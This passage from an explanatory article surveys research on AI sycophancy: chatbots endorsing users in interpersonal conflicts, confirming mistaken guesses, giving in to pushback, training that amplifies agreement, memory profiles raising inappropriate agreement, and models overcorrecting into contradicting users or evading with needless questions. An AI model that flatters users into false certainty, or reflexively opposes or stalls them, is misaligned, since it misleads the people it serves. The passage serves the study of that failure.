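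These rates count only replies that clearly endorsed or rejected the action. A typical model gave about 885 such replies to the 3,027 advice requests, so the 87% applies to fewer than a third of its replies.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being someone whom forum readers had judged to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either supported or criticised that person. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a supportive or critical chatbot for eight rounds. On seven-point scales, the supportive replies changed the average ratings by these amounts, compared with the critical ones:

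| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the reply's tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, varying the supposed author | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Neither a friendlier tone nor being told whether a human or an AI had written the reply made a clear difference to these judgements. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support. Participants still rated the supportive replies 9% to 15% higher for quality, trusted their source more, and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it. Some described the flattering chatbot as "objective" or "fair".

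The comparison exaggerates the effect of flattery alone, because the alternative was disapproval. According to the paper's 2025 preprint, one chatbot in the live chat was told to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and unjustified. Some of the difference may come from criticism making people doubt themselves. Nobody knew who had been at fault in the participants' own conflicts, so some who became more certain they were right may have been correct. A neutral comparison would help, but Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that people often read neutral replies as approval.

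### True examples, false certainty

An assistant can strengthen a mistaken belief without saying anything false. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, showed this with a puzzle. They told 557 people that 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule. The rule was that all three numbers were even. Participants guessed the rule three times, stating how sure they were each time, and received another sequence from a chatbot between guesses.

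Suppose someone thinks the rule is equally likely to be "even numbers going up by two" or "any even numbers", and the chatbot offers 8, 10, 12. The even numbers up to 100 make 125,000 possible sequences of three, and only 48 of them go up by two. If the chatbot had picked at random from the sequences that fit the rule, 8, 10, 12 would be about 2,600 times (125,000 ÷ 48) as likely under the narrower rule, and the person would be right to feel almost certain of that rule. But if the chatbot chose the sequence because it matched their guess, it is no evidence for either rule.

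Batista and Griffiths prove that this kind of help gets people no closer to the truth on average, while each person becomes more certain of whatever they happened to guess. The participants' results broadly fit the theory:

| How the chatbot chose its sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
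| To fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| GPT-5.1, with no instructions on choosing them | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot did about as badly as one told to confirm every guess. Most people missed the rule even with random sequences, but they became less sure of their wrong guesses.

A number puzzle has much lower stakes than a job, and people may hold their guesses about it less firmly, but the same thing could happen when a user suspects that their manager wants them out and asks what the signs are. The assistant might list short emails, cancelled meetings and a lack of new projects. The user recognises all three, although an overworked manager would produce them too. The assistant could reduce the problem by also listing what the user would expect to see if the suspicion were wrong.

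### Why training rewards agreement

The human ratings that teach models to guess instead of asking can also teach them to agree with the user. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one instructed to put accuracy before agreement, one with no special instructions, and two instructed to be mildly or strongly sycophantic. When a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version still ended with the right answer 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the version with no special instructions and 9% for the strongly sycophantic one.

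Real users liked the accurate version least. Among 200 people who discussed policy questions, it averaged 3.7 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.5 for the strongly sycophantic version, and 3.7 for trust, compared with 4.3 for the ordinary version. Another 198 people used one of the four versions for feedback on emails they had written, and the quality of their final drafts didn't detectably differ between versions. Adding more flattery to the ordinary version, which was already quite sycophantic, didn't improve its ratings.

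Naveed and Fain can't tell whether people disliked the disagreement or the way the assistant expressed it. If the problem is tone, developers might fix it by making disagreement warmer, but Ibrahim and colleagues found in 2026 that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

Even a slight preference for agreement can have a large effect. A common training method rewards highly rated replies and penalises the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. In the ideal result, the odds of a reply change by this factor:

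e^(extra reward ÷ β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model agrees with users half the time, agreeing earns an extra reward of 0.2, and β is 0.1. The odds of agreeing rise from 1 to e², or about 7.4, so the model now agrees 88% of the time. Dubois and colleagues cite a proof by Shapira and colleagues that training on human ratings amplifies sycophancy when endorsing the user's beliefs tends to earn more reward.

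People may prefer agreement less strongly than the usual explanation of sycophancy suggests. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three collections of human choices between replies. The chosen reply was more often the more agreeable one, but only by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and ties were the most common result. People also often preferred agreement when it was appropriate, such as when the user was right.

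The preference for agreeable replies was much stronger in some datasets than in others. For moral claims that the researchers' grader judged invalid, voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, favoured the more agreeable reply by 23 points. Annotators for Community Alignment, a collection designed to capture diverse values across five countries, favoured the less agreeable reply by 2 points. Developers can therefore reduce the pressure toward sycophancy by choosing whose ratings they use and checking which replies they reward when a user is wrong.

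Language models that grade replies can introduce the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write marking instructions for values such as supportiveness. The instructions for "social harmony" rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small Llama model with each of 20 values either emphasised or suppressed. It agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases when they emphasised the value and 36.9% when they suppressed it. They had picked values likely to produce this effect, and 20 values chosen at random had no consistent effect. The result shows how a kind-sounding instruction can encourage sycophancy, but not how often this happens in commercial training.

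### What memory adds

Memory can help an assistant tell a settled decision from a passing mood, but it also gives the assistant more of the user's opinions to agree with. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on 3,298 messages designed to draw inappropriate agreement, each written for a particular fictional user. Putting a one-paragraph profile of that user just before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The increases ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

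A profile of somebody else had little effect, so the extra text didn't cause the increase. Long personal conversations raised the rate by about 2 points, even when they were with a different fictional user. A long conversation about maths, science and coding lowered it slightly. Placing that technical conversation between the profile and the message reduced the profile's effect to about 4 points.

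The models also gave in most to users who seemed least willing to hear disagreement, which resembles Dubois and colleagues' result for convictions. Without any profile, the models agreed inappropriately with these users in 34% of cases, compared with 14% for the most open users. The users were fictional and the messages were meant to be difficult, so these figures don't show how often memory misleads an assistant in ordinary use.

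Suppose an assistant has stored the note "manager undermines her" after several conversations, and the user now asks whether her manager was unfair to give a project to a colleague. The note records what the user said, but the assistant may treat it as fact. Writing "says her manager undermines her" would help a little. The researchers suggest leaving profiles out altogether when a question may call for correction. An assistant could still use them for practical details, such as the user's notice period.

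### Leaning against the user

Developers who train models to resist flattery can push them too far. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, looked for this by measuring changes in both directions. He tested 45 models in July 2026 and had tested 106 by October. The models answered yes or no to 20 personal decisions, such as whether to rent or buy a home. Parikh asked about both options in separate conversations, so that a model's own preference would cancel out. These are the average shares of "yes" answers:

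| How the user asked | One option named | Both options named | "Should I go with…?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | 48% | 31% | 71% |
| Ending in "right?" | 41% | 29% | 54% |
| Ending in "maybe?" | 68% | 59% | 75% |

When the user named one option, adding "right?" made 35 models agree significantly less and only 8 significantly more. In most families, the newer models resisted more strongly. GPT-3.5 Turbo agreed 4 points more often with "Buying is the better choice, right?" than with the neutral question, while GPT-6.1 Sol agreed 28 points less often.

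When a user instead wrote "I've settled on buying. Is it the better choice?", the same models' agreement rose by 24 points on average, and it rose in 105 of the 106. GPT-5.6 Luna's agreement fell 28 points for "right?" and rose 48 for "I've settled on". A model that discounted what users hoped to hear would treat both messages alike, so the models seem to have learned resistance to a particular way of asking rather than healthy independence.

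The agreement with tentative users is also hard to justify on the merits. When the user names both options, only one can be the better choice, so a consistent model could say yes at most half the time on average. With "maybe?", the models said yes 59% of the time. Some of this agreement may not be sycophancy, since "buying is the better choice, maybe?" could mean "might buying be better?"

Parikh's results have limits in the other direction too. A "no" might be a refusal to judge, and the apparent resistance depends on which neutral question he compares it with. With both options named, "right?" lowered agreement by only 1 point on average. The yes-or-no format also rules out the best answer to someone who has settled on buying. The user's decision gives the assistant a reason not to reopen the choice, but it doesn't make buying better. If the assistant could write a sentence, it could say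 that both options are reasonable and move on to mortgages.

### The cost of contradicting people

Users are often right, especially about their own lives. In the experiment by Seo and colleagues, every model was most accurate when the user suggested a correct answer. A model that ignored users' suggestions would have avoided the harm from wrong ones, but it would also have lost this benefit.

Suppose 100 users tell an assistant how much notice their contracts require, and 90 are right. If the assistant challenges everyone, it might correct all 10 mistakes. But if one in ten of the users who were right backs down, nine people now believe something false, so the number who are wrong has only fallen from 10 to nine. People do seem to lose confidence when an assistant pushes back. In Naveed and Fain's policy discussions, participants' confidence in their opinions fell in 13.9% of conversations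 with the accurate version, compared with 3.6% with the ordinary one. Those policy questions had no correct answers, so the drop can't show whether participants had good reason to become less sure.

Some remedies for sycophancy make overcorrection worse. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, measured how much a model's answers follow the user's hints:

*S* = log₁₀ (share of "yes" when the user hints at yes ÷ share of "yes" when the user hints at no)

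A score of zero means the hint makes no difference, and a score of 1 means "yes" is ten times as common when the user hints at it. Negative scores mean the model leans against the user. Telling models not to be sycophantic had mixed results and made some of them more sycophantic.

The researchers then gave models worked examples of a five-step exercise. The model identifies what the user is suggesting, considers how it would answer if they suggested the opposite, consults its general knowledge, answers as if the user had suggested nothing, and gives a final answer. On contested questions where the user sounded certain, this cut Claude Opus 4.6's score from 1.40 to 0.02. But Claude Haiku 4.5 already leaned slightly against users on these questions, and the exercise made it lean further against them. Developers therefore need to know which way a model leans before they correct it.

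Imagining the opposite message is still a useful check on the assistant's opinions, though not on its help. Suppose the user from the start of this section had described the same meeting but written, "I'm staying, and I was wrong to walk out." The assistant's view of the walkout should be the same, because the facts are the same, but it should write something different for the user, perhaps a note to the manager instead of a resignation letter. Helping someone carry out a decision doesn't require endorsing it. If the assistant's view of the walkout changes too, it is probably telling the user what they want to hear.

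### When a question is an evasion

An assistant that tries to avoid both flattering and contradicting people may favor clarifying questions because they don't commit it to a position. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' seven-step scale of agreeability places clarifying questions between a soft challenge and a neutral reply. Whether a question belongs there depends on what the assistant already knows.

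Suppose a user has uploaded an employment contract that requires four weeks' notice, and writes, "I only have to give two weeks, so I'll put that in the letter." Asking "What makes you think it's two weeks?" would be evasive, because no answer will change the contract's wording and the user may take the question as curiosity. The assistant should say that the contract requires four weeks. It could then ask whether the user and the company have agreed on a shorter period, because that would affect the date in the letter.

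Checking whether a question is worth asking therefore also helps the assistant detect its own evasion. If it would give the same verdict after every plausible answer, it should give the verdict now. When someone asks "Was I wrong to miss my sister's wedding?" without saying why they missed it, they have left out something that matters, and the assistant can fairly ask "Did she know you weren't coming?" If they have already explained that they forgot to tell her and went to a football match, asking how they feel about it only postpones an unwelcome answer.

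Evasion can do harm because people may take it as approval. Neutral replies had this effect in research by Cheng, Lee and colleagues. A user who asks whether they were justified in leaving and gets "What would you like to happen next?" may well conclude that the assistant saw nothing wrong with walking out.

Asking what kind of reply the user wants is easier to defend. The crowdworkers were quite evenly split over whether a person asking an AI wanted comfort or information, so the answer to "Do you want my view of what happened, or help with what to do now?" could easily change what the assistant writes. If the user chooses help, the assistant can leave out its opinion of the walkout. It should still mention the four weeks' notice, because the user needs that to write the letter.
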